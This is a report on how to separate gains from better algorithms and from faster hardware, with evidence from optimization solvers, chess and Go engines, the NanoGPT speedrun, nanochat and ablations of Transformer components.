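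Faster machines would have done little for the problems that the old solvers could not finish. Koch and colleagues found that only 14 problems took the old solvers between 2 and 24 hours, so a computer twelve times faster would have let those solvers finish only 14 more problems within two hours. Better algorithms can do more because they shrink the search. On one problem, the number of subproblems fell from 28,354 to 1, and the running time fell from 32 hours on the old machine to under 3 seconds on the new one. The hardware accounts for a factor of about 20 in the total speedup of nearly 44,000.

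### New solvers on old machines

In his 2015 slides, Bixby estimates that current MIP software on a 1991 machine would be about 400 times faster than 1991 software on a current machine. That ratio depends heavily on his chained average. His figures imply that machines had become about 2,800 times faster. If Lodi's 67.9 replaces the 29,000 for the CPLEX years, the software speedup falls to about 2,600 and the two options are nearly equal. The true ratio probably lies between these two results, since Lodi's figure is likely too low.

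Fichte and colleagues made this comparison for SAT. They ran three solvers dating from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on both a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999 and a Xeon server from 2019. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of the 200 problems. The table gives the number solved.

| Solver | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
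| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Solved by at least one old solver | 87 | 124 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| Solved by at least one new solver | 124 | 198 |

New solvers on the old machine solved an average of 94 problems each, compared with 80 for old solvers on the new machine. Each group solved 124 problems if we count every problem that at least one of its solvers solved. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms matter at least as much as hardware.

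Replacing either the old solvers or the old machine with new ones adds 37 solved problems, but replacing both adds 111. Much of the progress therefore can't be credited to software or hardware alone. For example, MapleSat solved the most problems on the new machine but the fewest of the three new solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it for modern hardware.

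The experiment probably understates the full contribution of algorithms to SAT solving, because all three old solvers already used clause learning. The problems also had to be small enough for a 1999 computer, so the test excluded the very large ones in recent contests. The number of problems solved cannot be converted into a multiple of computing power, because solving twice as many problems may require a computer far more than twice as fast.

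### Parallel and graphics processors

Comparing solvers on the same machine is harder when a new algorithm depends on a new kind of hardware. Barrier algorithms, which solve a linear program by moving through the interior of the permitted region, can divide their work among many processor cores. Bixby reported in 2012 that developers had essentially failed to do this with simplex algorithms. As a result, adding cores can change which algorithm is fastest.

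Koch and colleagues describe a linear program with 29 million variables that no solver could handle when researchers published it in January 2008. In April 2009, CPLEX solved it after 139 days. About ten years later, newer software on a machine with 88 cores and 2 terabytes of memory solved it in 16.5 hours. This speedup of about 200 times combines the effects of better software, more cores and more memory. No finite speedup can be calculated for January 2008 to April 2009, because there is no initial solution time to compare against.

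Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also train most AI models, make it even harder to separate gains from algorithms and gains from hardware. In 2020 Koch and colleagues knew of no leading LP or MIP solver that used GPUs, which are best at dense calculations, while solvers mostly work with tables in which nearly every entry is zero. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), developers have since made increasingly effective use of GPUs for linear programs. The same survey puts the speedup of MIP solvers since the early 2000s at between a thousand and a million times, for algorithms and hardware together.

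Suppose an established solver takes 50 seconds on an ordinary processor and cannot run on a GPU. A new method takes 100 seconds on the ordinary processor and 5 seconds on a GPU. The new method is slower on the ordinary processor, and there is no old result to compare it with on the GPU. Yet a user who adopts both the method and the GPU gets the answer in a tenth of the time. Neither change alone gives any speedup, so there is no unique way to divide the gain between them.

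## Chess and Go programs

Researchers can compare two versions of a solver by running time, because both give the same answer. A better chess program plays better moves in the same amount of time. Researchers therefore measure playing strength, then estimate how much more computation the old program would need to play as well as the new one. Most of the uncertainty comes from this estimate.

### Searching a tree of moves

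A chess program looks ahead by building a tree of positions. It tries each of its own moves, then each reply, and so on to a chosen depth. An evaluation function scores the final positions, in the simplest case by counting the pieces on each side. The program then works backward from those scores, assuming that each player picks their best move. *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) puts the average number of moves available in a chess position at about 35. Looking ahead eight half-moves, four by each player, therefore leads to 35⁸, or about 2.25 trillion, final positions.

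Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same decision as an exhaustive search while examining far fewer positions. Suppose the program has found that move A leaves it at least a pawn ahead, whatever the opponent does. It then tries move B and finds that the opponent's first reply wins a knight. None of the other 34 replies can make B better than A, because the opponent can always choose the first one, so the program rejects B without examining them.

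How much this saves depends on the order in which the program tries moves. If it always tries the worst move first, it saves nothing. If it always tries the best move first, then with W moves per position and a depth of D half-moves, the number of final positions falls from Wᴰ to

W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1

where the brackets mean rounding D/2 up and down. For 35 moves and eight half-moves, this is 35⁴ + 35⁴ − 1, or about 3 million, which is 750,000 times fewer. The exponent halves because, to show that a move is good, the program has to check every reply but needs only one good answer to each. With a budget of 3 million positions, a full search would get only four half-moves deep, so ideal pruning doubles the depth. The saving also grows with depth, from about 600-fold at four half-moves to more than 900 million-fold at twelve.

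According to *Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning*, an online textbook chapter, real chess programs order their moves almost perfectly. They use simple rules, such as trying captures first, or first trying a move that refuted a similar line elsewhere in the tree. Marsland dates the idea of pruning to 1958 at the latest, so most of the rating records discussed below show gains beyond those from pruning.

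### Selective search, stored positions and learned evaluation

Different sequences of moves often lead to the same position. Programs keep a table of the positions they have searched and look up the result when one recurs, which saves computation but uses more memory.

Programs also search some lines more deeply than others. Stopping in the middle of an exchange of pieces gives a misleading count of material, so programs follow captures until the position is quiet. Many also skip moves that look unpromising. Unlike alpha-beta pruning, which never changes the result, this may miss the winning move. In 1986 Marsland advised against such methods as unreliable, but acknowledged that they might shrink the search tree below even the ideal alpha-beta size. Modern chess engines rely on them heavily.

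The largest recent change is in evaluation. Programmers used to write the evaluation function by hand, assigning points for features such as pawn structure and king safety. In August 2020 Stockfish, a leading open-source engine, adopted a small neural network called NNUE, which programmers had first used for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* explains that developers trained the network on evaluations of millions of positions, each from a search of moderate depth. The network condenses the results of these searches into one quick calculation. It runs on ordinary processors, partly because a move changes only part of its input.

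Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* reports that the new version of Stockfish was about 100 rating points stronger while examining half as many positions per second. Anyone measuring progress in positions per second would have recorded a decline. Stockfish 16.1 later removed the handwritten evaluation altogether, according to its release notes on Lichess.

### From rating points to a computing factor

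The Elo system rates players so that the difference between two ratings predicts the result. A player rated d points higher should score an average of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, with a draw counting as half. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 points means 91%.

To convert points into computation, one measures how many points an engine gains when its computing budget doubles. If a doubling adds r points, a software improvement of G points is worth a factor of

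2^(G/r)

A common rule of thumb among chess programmers is that doubling computing speed adds 70 Elo points. On CCRL, a rating list that compares many engines, Stockfish 13 from 2021 is rated 379 points above Stockfish 3 from 2013. By that rule, the improvement is equivalent to 5.4 doublings, or a speedup of about 43 times.

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), a post by the user hippke on the discussion site LessWrong, tested the same pair directly. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much computation (uncertainty range 30 to 35) to match Stockfish 13, or a factor of about 1.54 a year. All the games lasted 30 seconds or less, so the result may not hold for slower games.

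The rule of thumb worked well here only because the 379-point gap came from a list with many different engines. In Stockfish's own tests, where versions of the engine play each other, the gap is 631 points. At 70 points per doubling, that would be a factor of about 500.

The points gained per doubling vary even more. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), hippke repeatedly matched Stockfish 8 against a copy of itself that had half the computation. The table shows some of the results and the increase in computation that would be equivalent to a 100-point gain at each rate.

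| Positions examined per move, before and after halving | Elo points lost | Computing factor equal to 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million to 8.7 million | 14 | 140 |
| 4.4 million to 2.2 million | 28 | 12 |
| 273,000 to 137,000 | 53 | 3.7 |
| 68,000 to 34,000 | 86 | 2.2 |
| 8,500 to 4,300 | 335 | 1.2 |

The same 100 points can therefore mean a 20% saving in computation or a saving of more than a hundredfold. At the strong end, engines make few mistakes, so extra computation changes few results, and a small error in r produces a huge error in the factor. The value of 14 comes from only 100 games, which leaves a standard error of around 20 points even if most games are draws. The decline in r is better supported because other experiments also show it, but it starts at different amounts of computation. The engine Houdini 3 drops below 70 points per doubling at about 4 million positions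 per move, and Stockfish 8 does so at about 1 million.

### Grace's chess and Go data

Grace found that the best chess programs, running on the hardware of their day, gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. She attributes about half of this to hardware but calls the estimates very noisy. One estimate uses the rule that a computer six times faster can search one level deeper. In the 1970s Ken Thompson played versions of his program Belle against each other and found that each extra level added about 200 points, though less above a rating of 2,000. Together, the rule and the 200-point figure imply a gain of 77 points per doubling of computer speed.

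The 25 points a year from software would then be equivalent to a 1.25-fold speedup each year. But when a Swedish rating list moved to faster machines in 2008, Grace could attribute no more than about 30 points to the doubling of processor speed. At 30 points per doubling, the same 25 points are equivalent to a 1.8-fold speedup each year.

Go programs improved by about one stone a year over three decades. A handicap stone is an extra piece that the weaker player places on the board before the game starts. In two experiments that Grace reviewed, doubling the computation added around 100 Elo points, with smaller gains as programs became stronger. She again concludes that hardware could account for about half of the progress.

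Progress in individual Go contests was less regular than the average. In the Ing challenge, which ran until 2000, programs played strong teenagers and received a large handicap. The smallest handicap with which a program had won fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and did not change over another three years. Part of this unevenness comes from the rules, which allowed progress to be recorded only in steps of two stones.

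### New engines on old computers

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. It had 30 general-purpose processors and 480 special chess chips, and examined 200 million positions a second, according to *Chess*, a post on the blog Coding Horror. This raises the question of how much less hardware would have been enough with today's software. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), hippke uses "hardware overhang" for a situation in which computers are already powerful enough for a task but the algorithms are not.

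To measure how much better software contributed, hippke limited the number of positions Stockfish 8 could examine and had it play 10,000 matches against slower versions of itself and older engines. hippke then used published benchmarks to match each limit to a processor and a year. Stockfish 8 fell to Kasparov's level, about 2,850 points, at 68 million instructions per second. A 100 MHz 486, a desktop processor from 1994, runs 70 million. By this estimate, an ordinary PC running Stockfish 8 could have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did, and better software was equivalent to having 100 to 1,000 times more computation.

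The 2021 repetition measured Stockfish's speed on old processors directly instead of inferring it from instructions per second. This moved the date from 1994 to 1997. PC programs of the time reached the same level only around 2006, so the overhang was about ten years, down from about 15 by the earlier method.

The revised date is also uncertain. In the repetition, Stockfish 8 reaches 2,850 points at roughly 80,000 positions per move. The calibration games allowed 22.5 seconds per move, so this is about 3,700 positions per second. A 386 from 1989 searched 1,000 positions per second and a Pentium from 1995 searched 6,200, which points to a date before 1997. With three minutes per move, as in a championship game, the 386 would have been fast enough. Hippke allows for an error of "a factor of a few" in matching speeds to years. Ratings from games between programs also may not be comparable to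 Kasparov's rating, which came from games against people.

The 2020 experiment also gave Stockfish 1 gigabyte of memory, which hippke conceded in a comment on the post was almost unheard of on a 486. Later tests suggested that memory makes a difference of only a few points. In another respect the experiment understates Stockfish's strength on old hardware, because its developers never tuned it for such slow machines, and hippke thinks that doing so might speed it up severalfold. Similarly, if self-play exaggerates the points lost at each halving, Stockfish would be stronger on old hardware than the repetition suggests.

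Running a new chess engine on an old machine measures only part of the progress in software. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) that some software improvements help only when computation is plentiful. He offered up to $10,000 for a test that would measure both how little computation a new engine needs to equal an old engine on old hardware and how much an old engine needs to equal a new engine on new hardware.

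Hippke compared Rebel 6, a strong chess engine of the mid-1990s, with Stockfish 13 by slowing down the new engine and by speeding up the old one. Stockfish searching 20,000 positions per move was about as strong as Rebel searching 16 million, a factor of 800. Speeding up Rebel did not give a clear answer. On a modern server, it drew 18 of 1,911 games against Stockfish and lost the rest, which put it 941 Elo points behind.

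The two directions give very different estimates of the progress between the same two programs. Running Rebel on modern hardware, with about 200 times the computation of a 1994 machine, added 274 points, or 36 per doubling. At that rate it would need roughly another 26 doublings to catch up, a factor of about 70 million, and diminishing returns would raise this further. Over 25 years, a factor of 800 works out to 1.3 per year, and a factor of 70 million to about 2.1 per year.

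The share of progress credited to software also depends on the period measured. Hippke attributes 50 to 70% of the rating gain between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 to algorithms, but 77% of the gain since Rebel, an older program. Each doubling of computing power adds fewer rating points than the last, so hardware's share shrinks as the period gets longer. Grace's estimate that software accounts for about half of progress also depends on the period.

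### Steady gains and jumps

For most of its history, computer chess improved smoothly. On the Swedish list, the best program gained about 50 points a year between 1985 and 2007. Grace found that virtually all progress between 2006 and 2013 came in one jump in 2008, when version 3 of the engine Rybka appeared. The jump also appeared on two other lists that had not changed their hardware, which is evidence against Hippke's view that it was an artifact of the Swedish list changing its hardware at the same time.

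Neural networks barely changed the rate of improvement in chess programs. According to its developers, Stockfish 14, from 2021, was at least 400 points stronger than Stockfish 7, from 2016, a gain of about 80 points a year. The first network added 100 points, equal to about 15 months of progress at that rate.

In Go, learned evaluation had a much larger effect. Grace's data end in 2013, when the best programs played like strong amateurs. Improving by one stone a year, they would have been about three stones stronger by 2016, but probably still weaker than the top professionals. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one without a handicap.

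The difference probably comes from what the networks replaced. A chess program can judge most quiet positions fairly well by counting pieces, and Stockfish's network improved on an evaluation that was already good. In Go, all stones have the same value and a typical position offers far more moves. Earlier Go programs judged a position by playing out many partly random games from it and counting the wins. AlphaGo added networks that picked promising moves and estimated who was winning. Extrapolating from the earlier record could not have predicted this gain, because it did not come from refining the old method.

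Only part of the jump came from algorithms. Individuals, pairs and university groups had written the earlier programs, and DeepMind had far more computing power. A commenter on Christiano's post argues that the improvement came mainly from hardware that made neural networks practical, since the search methods were old. The commenter also reports that KataGo, a later Go engine, holds a strong amateur rank on one processor core while running its search only once per move, and that older engines cannot reach this rank even on large clusters. If so, the gain in play cannot be expressed as a finite multiple of computing power. The comparison also leaves out the computation needed for training, although that fell too, for example from AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero.

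Another commenter objects that chess is a biased choice for studying progress, because a game with a long, consistent record is likely to be one without breakthroughs. Go also had a long and fairly steady record until 2016. Thirty years of regular gains can therefore be a good guide to how well an existing method will perform next year without being much help in predicting when a new method will replace it.

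Chess engines have continued to improve. Stockfish's developers report gains of up to 46 rating points for version 18, released in January 2026, and up to 44 more for version 19, released that September. That is at most about 45 points a year since version 17 appeared in September 2024, down from 80 a year between 2016 and 2021. But ratings now measure differences between the best engines poorly. On *scct unofficial 5* (2026), a hobbyist's rating list, Stockfish 18 is only 3 points above Stockfish 17, and 73% of its games were draws.

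Analysis time is a better measure at this level. Stockfish's developers say that Stockfish 17 analyzes games at least six times faster than Stockfish 14 at roughly the same quality. The two versions are a little over three years apart, so the speedup is about 1.8-fold a year, slightly more than the 1.54-fold a year measured between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13.

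## Training to a fixed target with less computing

Researchers can compare neural networks much as they compare solvers if they first fix a target level of performance. They then take the ratio of the least computation needed to reach that target at two dates. This ratio is already a multiple of computing power, so it avoids the uncertain conversion that chess ratings require, but it depends on the target and on how efficient the first record was.

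### AlexNet-level image recognition

Hernandez and Brown set their target at the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. They trained a copy of it on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. The right label was among its top five predictions for 79.1% of the test images. They then trained later networks, mostly from public code, and measured the computation each needed to reach the same accuracy.

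The number of training operations is the operations per image multiplied by the number of images and the number of passes through the collection. AlexNet took 90 passes at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, took 4 passes at 0.39 billion. The number of passes fell by a factor of 22 and the operations per image by a factor of 2, so the total fell by a factor of 44. Hernandez and Brown estimate that the total halved every 16 months, which is a fall by a factor of 1.68 a year.

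Some records improved only one of the two numbers. GoogLeNet (2014) needed 2.6 times as much computing per pass as AlexNet, but 11 times fewer passes. Some of the gain also came from choosing a network of the right size. Hernandez and Brown cut the computing needed by a factor of 2.1 just by shrinking a later network, ResNet-50, to suit AlexNet's modest accuracy.

The factor of 44 depends on details of the training runs. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the factor would have been 30. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step adjusts the parameters, matters even more. With the usual schedule, many of the newer networks reached the target on the 31st pass, when the schedule cut the learning rate tenfold. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule for every network except AlexNet, which often raised the measured efficiency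 by a factor of 2 to 4 and barely changed the final accuracy. Other choices lowered the measured gain. The copy of AlexNet probably started from better initial parameters than the original did, and the designers of later networks were aiming at much higher accuracy than 79.1%.

Hernandez and Brown made rougher estimates for other targets.

| Target | More efficient system | Period | Reduction in computation | Halving time |
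|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 level | EfficientNet-b1 | 4 years | 10 | 17 months |
| English–French translation, Seq2Seq level | Transformer | 3 years | 61 | 6 months |
| English–French translation, GNMT level | Transformer | 1 year | 9 | 4 months |
| Go, AlphaGo Zero level | AlphaZero | 1 year | 8 | 4 months |
| The video game Dota 2, OpenAI Five level | OpenAI Five, retrained | 2 months | 5 | 25 days |

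Judging by the first row, the rate in image recognition seems to depend little on the target. But OpenAI's online summary of the paper lists 17 and 0.75 units of computation for the two networks, a factor of 23 instead of 10, so the agreement may be an accident. Hernandez and Brown warn that the Go and Dota 2 figures cover short periods and mostly reflect the work of one research group. Extrapolated to a full year, the Dota 2 result would be a gain of more than 15,000 times. Part of the Dota 2 gain came from having a stable target, whereas the game's developers had changed the rules about every two weeks during the original ten months of training.

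OpenAI set up a public table of efficiency records and invited researchers to submit new ones, but in April 2024 the newest entries still dated from May 2019. Researchers have since turned to statistical estimates that use many image-recognition models at once. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, still cited the rate of 1.68 a year as his team's 2020 result, and guessed that the rate had risen to about 4 a year. Steven Byrnes disputes that guess in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

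### The NanoGPT speedrun

Since 2024, programmers have applied the same method to language models in an open contest, the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants try to train a model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. At that loss, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct next token is about 1 in 27, measured on a fixed sample of web text from the FineWeb collection.

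The rules appear in Ecosyste.ms' *NanoGPT (124M) in 3 minutes*, a copy of the contest's page from early 2025. Contestants may change the network or the training procedure, but not the text or how it is divided into tokens. One run reached the target in 2.77 minutes, when the record was about 3 minutes, but did not count because it used a more efficient set of tokens. Because the final loss varies by chance, contestants must also submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that the average loss is no higher than 3.28.

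The baseline is a 2024 program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that reproduces the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The model has 124 million parameters, and training it took 45 minutes and 10 billion tokens. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026), an account by one of the three students who set the record, reports that it stood at 81.2 seconds by May 2026, about 33 times faster. The table shows some of the steps. The early ones are from the contest's page, and the early 2026 one is from *Aster* (2026), which describes an AI system that made the improvement.

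| Date | Change | Record before and after | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Tuned learning rate, newer way of encoding the order of tokens | 45 to 31.4 minutes | 1.43 |
| October 2024 | Muon, a new optimizer | 31.4 to 24.9 minutes | 1.26 |
| October 2024 | Several changes to the network's design and initial parameters | 22.3 to 15.2 minutes | 1.47 |
| October 2024 | New version of PyTorch, the software library | 13.1 to 12.0 minutes | 1.09 |
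| November 2024 | FlexAttention, a faster way to program which tokens the model compares | 7.2 to 5.03 minutes | 1.43 |
| January 2025 | Lower cap on the model's output scores | 3.57 to 3.4 minutes | 1.05 |
| Early 2026 | More efficient memory access on the chips | 96.8 to 95.2 seconds | 1.02 |
| May 2026 | Small learned correction inside the network | 81.8 to 81.2 seconds | 1.01 |

An optimizer is the rule that turns the model's errors into changes to its parameters. Muon rescales each change so that it is about equally large in every direction. The contest's page estimates that Muon needs about two-thirds as much text as Adam, the standard optimizer.

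*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) sorts most of the early records into categories. Nine improvements cut the training time from 45 to 7.8 minutes. Multiplying their speedups within each category shows that changes to the network's architecture made training 2.1 times faster, changes to the optimizer 1.4 times, and the first record's mixture of tuning and position encoding 1.4 times. Parallelization, the software library and a shorter number format together made it 1.3 times faster.

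METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, classified all 77 records up to March 2026, when the total speedup was 31-fold. Most of the gain came from existing research. Techniques that contestants imported directly account for a factor of 6.7, techniques they adapted for 3.0, and new inventions for only 1.6. Changes that METR rates as shallow or moderate, such as adjusting a setting or adopting a new library, account for a factor of about 21, which leaves a factor of 1.5 for deeper ideas.

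The late records show that little room for improvement is left. The students who set the May 2026 record tried about two dozen kinds of change, most of which made the results worse. Cutting training from 1,440 steps to 1,410 saved time but left the average loss at 3.283, just above the target. They then added a correction that removes some of the information the network would otherwise repeat about the current token, with 36 extra learned parameters to set its strength. This lowered the loss to 3.279 with the shorter training, for a net saving of about half a second. METR (2026) estimates very roughly that each further 1% improvement costs $2,500 in human labor.

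### From a 33-fold speedup to a yearly rate

A 33-fold speedup in two years averages nearly 6-fold a year, but much of it came from contestants catching up with the literature. By January 2025 they had cut the time 15-fold, mostly by applying published techniques to a model designed in 2019. From February 2025, when the organizers re-timed the record under new rules, to May 2026, the time fell by a further factor of 2.2, or about 1.8 a year. Progress was uneven even in this later period. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record stayed near 3 minutes until July 2025 and then dropped to 2 minutes 20 seconds.

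Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), instead spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2. He used AI systems to estimate the FLOP used for each record and found a gain of about 1.6 times a year, with training data and model size held fixed. This better describes the field as a whole, since many of the ideas predate the contest. It assumes that the baseline is as efficient as 2019 methods, which is only roughly true.

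Nearly all of the speedup came from using fewer FLOP. Gundlach attributes a factor of only about 1.1 over the whole contest to everything else, such as keeping the chips busier or using numbers with fewer bits. Figures on the contest's page roughly agree. By early 2025, training tokens had fallen from 10 billion to 0.73 billion, a factor of 13.7, and training time had fallen by a factor of 15. If each token took about as much computation as before, that leaves a factor of only 1.1 for everything else.

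That seems to conflict with the factor of 1.3 for parallelization, the software library and the number format in the early records, but some of those changes only made up for time that other improvements had added. One record came from dividing Muon's extra calculations among the eight chips. There was also little left to gain from implementation, because the baseline, Karpathy's 2024 program, already used FlashAttention and other efficient code. Implementation matters more when progress is measured from OpenAI's original training run in 2019. METR cites an estimate by Parker Whitfill that training became 707 times faster on fixed hardware, including such gains, although his figure for FLOP alone is also 1.6 to 1.7 times a year.

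Some of these savings may not carry over to larger models. Gundlach distinguishes methods whose benefit grows or shrinks steadily with scale from tricks that work only at one scale, such as a learning rate tuned for a particular model. He also suspects that contestants have optimized for the benchmark itself. The contest's organizer, Keller Jordan, agrees that some of the methods are unlikely to scale, and gives the cap on output scores as an example. Prime Intellect, a company that has run AI agents on the speedrun, does not strongly believe that its methods would be useful in real training.

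Much of the gain seems to survive a twelvefold increase in model size. In October 2024 Jordan used the record methods to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters for $233, and it matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of sentence completion. Karpathy's program had cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. By then the record at 124 million parameters had improved by a factor of 3.4 to 3.8, though the two measures differ. Developers have also used Muon to train two far larger language models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

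Methods that would work well in longer training can also fail in the contest. djdumpling reports that several new optimizers failed because they need more than 1,500 steps to warm up, which is longer than the whole run. Another change made each step faster, but the program had to recompile several times, which took more time than the faster steps saved.

### GPT-2 for $73

Karpathy's later project, nanochat, has a broader target. Contestants must beat the largest GPT-2, with about 1.5 billion parameters, on CORE, a combined score from 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and they may change the training data. The original model cost about $43,000 to train, according to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, using 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. In January 2026, Karpathy reported a better score after 3.04 hours on eight H100 chips, for about $73 (quoted in Willison, 2026).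 The cost had fallen 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. By March 2026 the time was down to 2 hours, according to Blockchain News, which would cost about $48 at the same hourly price.

Part of the fall in dollar cost comes from cheaper hardware. Byrnes tentatively divides the fall into factors. He calls this a sanity check and did not verify it in detail. The last column converts his factors into yearly rates.

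| Source of the gain | Factor over seven years | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 1.29 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 1.26 |
| Better implementation | 2.5 | 1.14 |
| Better training data | 8 | 1.35 |
| All four | 600 | 2.5 |

On these figures, software progress contributed a factor of 100, or 1.9 a year, but learning algorithms account for a factor of only 5 within that. Byrnes took the hardware factor from a trend of 30% a year and chose the other three so that all four would multiply to 600. If one factor is wrong, at least one of the others must be wrong too. Gundlach compares the peak speed and rental price of the two chips and finds a hardware gain of about 11 times, which would lower the software factor to 55, or 1.8 a year.

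Counting FLOP gives another check. According to Mintlify, which hosts documentation for nanochat, the $73 run used 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. OpenAI never published how many times GPT-2 went through its training text. Gundlach assumes 10 passes, or 100 billion tokens, which implies about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP and a 21-fold reduction. With 20 passes, another estimate he cites, the reduction would be about 45-fold. Byrnes's factors for learning algorithms and data multiply to 40, close to the upper figure. But 21 also fits the fall in cost if Gundlach's hardware factor of 11 replaces Byrnes's 6, because 21 × 11 × 2.5 is about 580. The price and the final score are not enough to determine which way of dividing the fall in cost is right.

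Data is the hardest factor to isolate. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on pages linked from Reddit, while nanochat used FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational text. Byrnes would be shocked if the better text were not a major reason for the higher test scores. Gundlach thinks a better dataset of the same size cut the computing needed by a factor of 2 to 4, and the rest of the saving came from using data better, for example by training on more fresh text instead of repeating the same pages. FineWeb-Edu may also resemble the tests more closely than the pages linked from Reddit do. If so, some of the saving would disappear on other tasks.

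### Scale, new capabilities and old targets

The models in these contests are tiny by current standards. Using the approximation C ≈ 6ND, a speedrun entry from early 2025 took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP is nearly 20 million times larger. A method that saves 10% of the computation at the smaller scale and 90% at the larger one would show only a 10% gain in the speedrun. Gundlach finds no method in the contest whose benefit clearly grows strongly with scale, but the contest is unlikely to reveal one because it keeps model size roughly fixed.

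The fall in computation needed to reach AlexNet-level accuracy is catch-up progress. It starts with AlexNet, so it omits the advance from earlier methods, and Hernandez and Brown suggest that new capabilities of this kind might represent a further factor of 100 or more. It also covers only the final training run, and so excludes computation used to find the method, such as the automated search that produced EfficientNet's design.

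A contest's constraints affect which methods look like progress. *NanoGPT Slowrun*, a sister contest, fixes the training text at 100 million tokens, allows unlimited computation, and rewards the lowest loss. Large models and compute-heavy optimizers are promising there, though they would make a speedrun entry too slow. Developers who run short of good text before they run short of chips may learn more from Slowrun than from the speedrun.

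An old target becomes less informative as people stop caring about it and as the remaining gains shrink. Hernandez and Brown suggested that if efficiency doubled only every five years, it would be a clear sign that algorithmic progress had slowed. In the speedrun, such a slowdown could mean only that contestants had run out of ways to speed up the training of a small model that already takes little more than a minute. Gundlach expects fixed delays, such as loading data and preparing the chips, to take up a growing share of the time, and recommends counting FLOP and training tokens instead of seconds.

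## Experiments that take language-model progress apart

The speedrun can't show whether techniques that speed up the training of a small model would save more compute or less in a larger one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this while trying to explain a statistical estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for language models 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In ablations, they replaced one component of a model with an older version and measured how much more compute training then took. In scaling experiments, they trained old and new designs at many sizes and compared how quickly the loss fell.

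### Replacing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues ran the ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, is the network design behind nearly all current language models. For each variant, they tried several learning rates and recorded the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every variant could reach.

| Component | Older version | Newer version | Gain |
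|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function, the simple nonlinear step between calculations | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Encoding of the order of tokens | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44 |
| Position of normalization, which keeps numbers inside the network in a stable range | After each block | Before each block | 1.87 |
| Formula for normalization | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Inverse square root | Cosine | under 1.05 |
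| Optimizer | SGD | AdamW | 1.67 |

Multiplying these gains overstates their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro Transformer" with the older activation function, positional encoding, normalization and schedule. If the gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times more efficient than the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times more efficient.

They found a similar shortfall over a longer period. Before 2017, the standard design for language models was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary. A Transformer can access every earlier token directly. Multiplying the individual gains, including the gain from the change of design, predicts a 21.7-fold improvement from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold.

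This is probably because designers choose components that work well together. An old component can therefore do more harm in a modern model than it did in its original one, so ablations exaggerate its importance. The size of the shortfall is uncertain because it depends on the method of estimation. Curves fitted to many runs give the figures of 1.33 and 7.9, but individual training runs give 2.7 and 5.9, which nearly removes the shortfall for the Retro Transformer and widens it for the LSTM.

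Some changes are hard to test in such a small model, so Gundlach and colleagues took rough values from other papers: 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives a total of about 76, and 22,000 is still about 290 times as large.

### Why a gain can grow with scale

The missing factor could come from methods that save more as training runs grow. Suppose the removable part of the loss falls as aC^(−p) with the old method and as bC^(−q) with the new one, where C is training compute. If the new method's gain is f, training it on C/f gives the same loss as training the old method on C:

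b(C/f)^(−q) = aC^(−p)

Solving for f gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/q) × C^(1 − p/q)

If p equals q, the last factor is 1 and the gain is the same at every scale. If q is larger, the new method's loss falls faster and the gain grows with compute.

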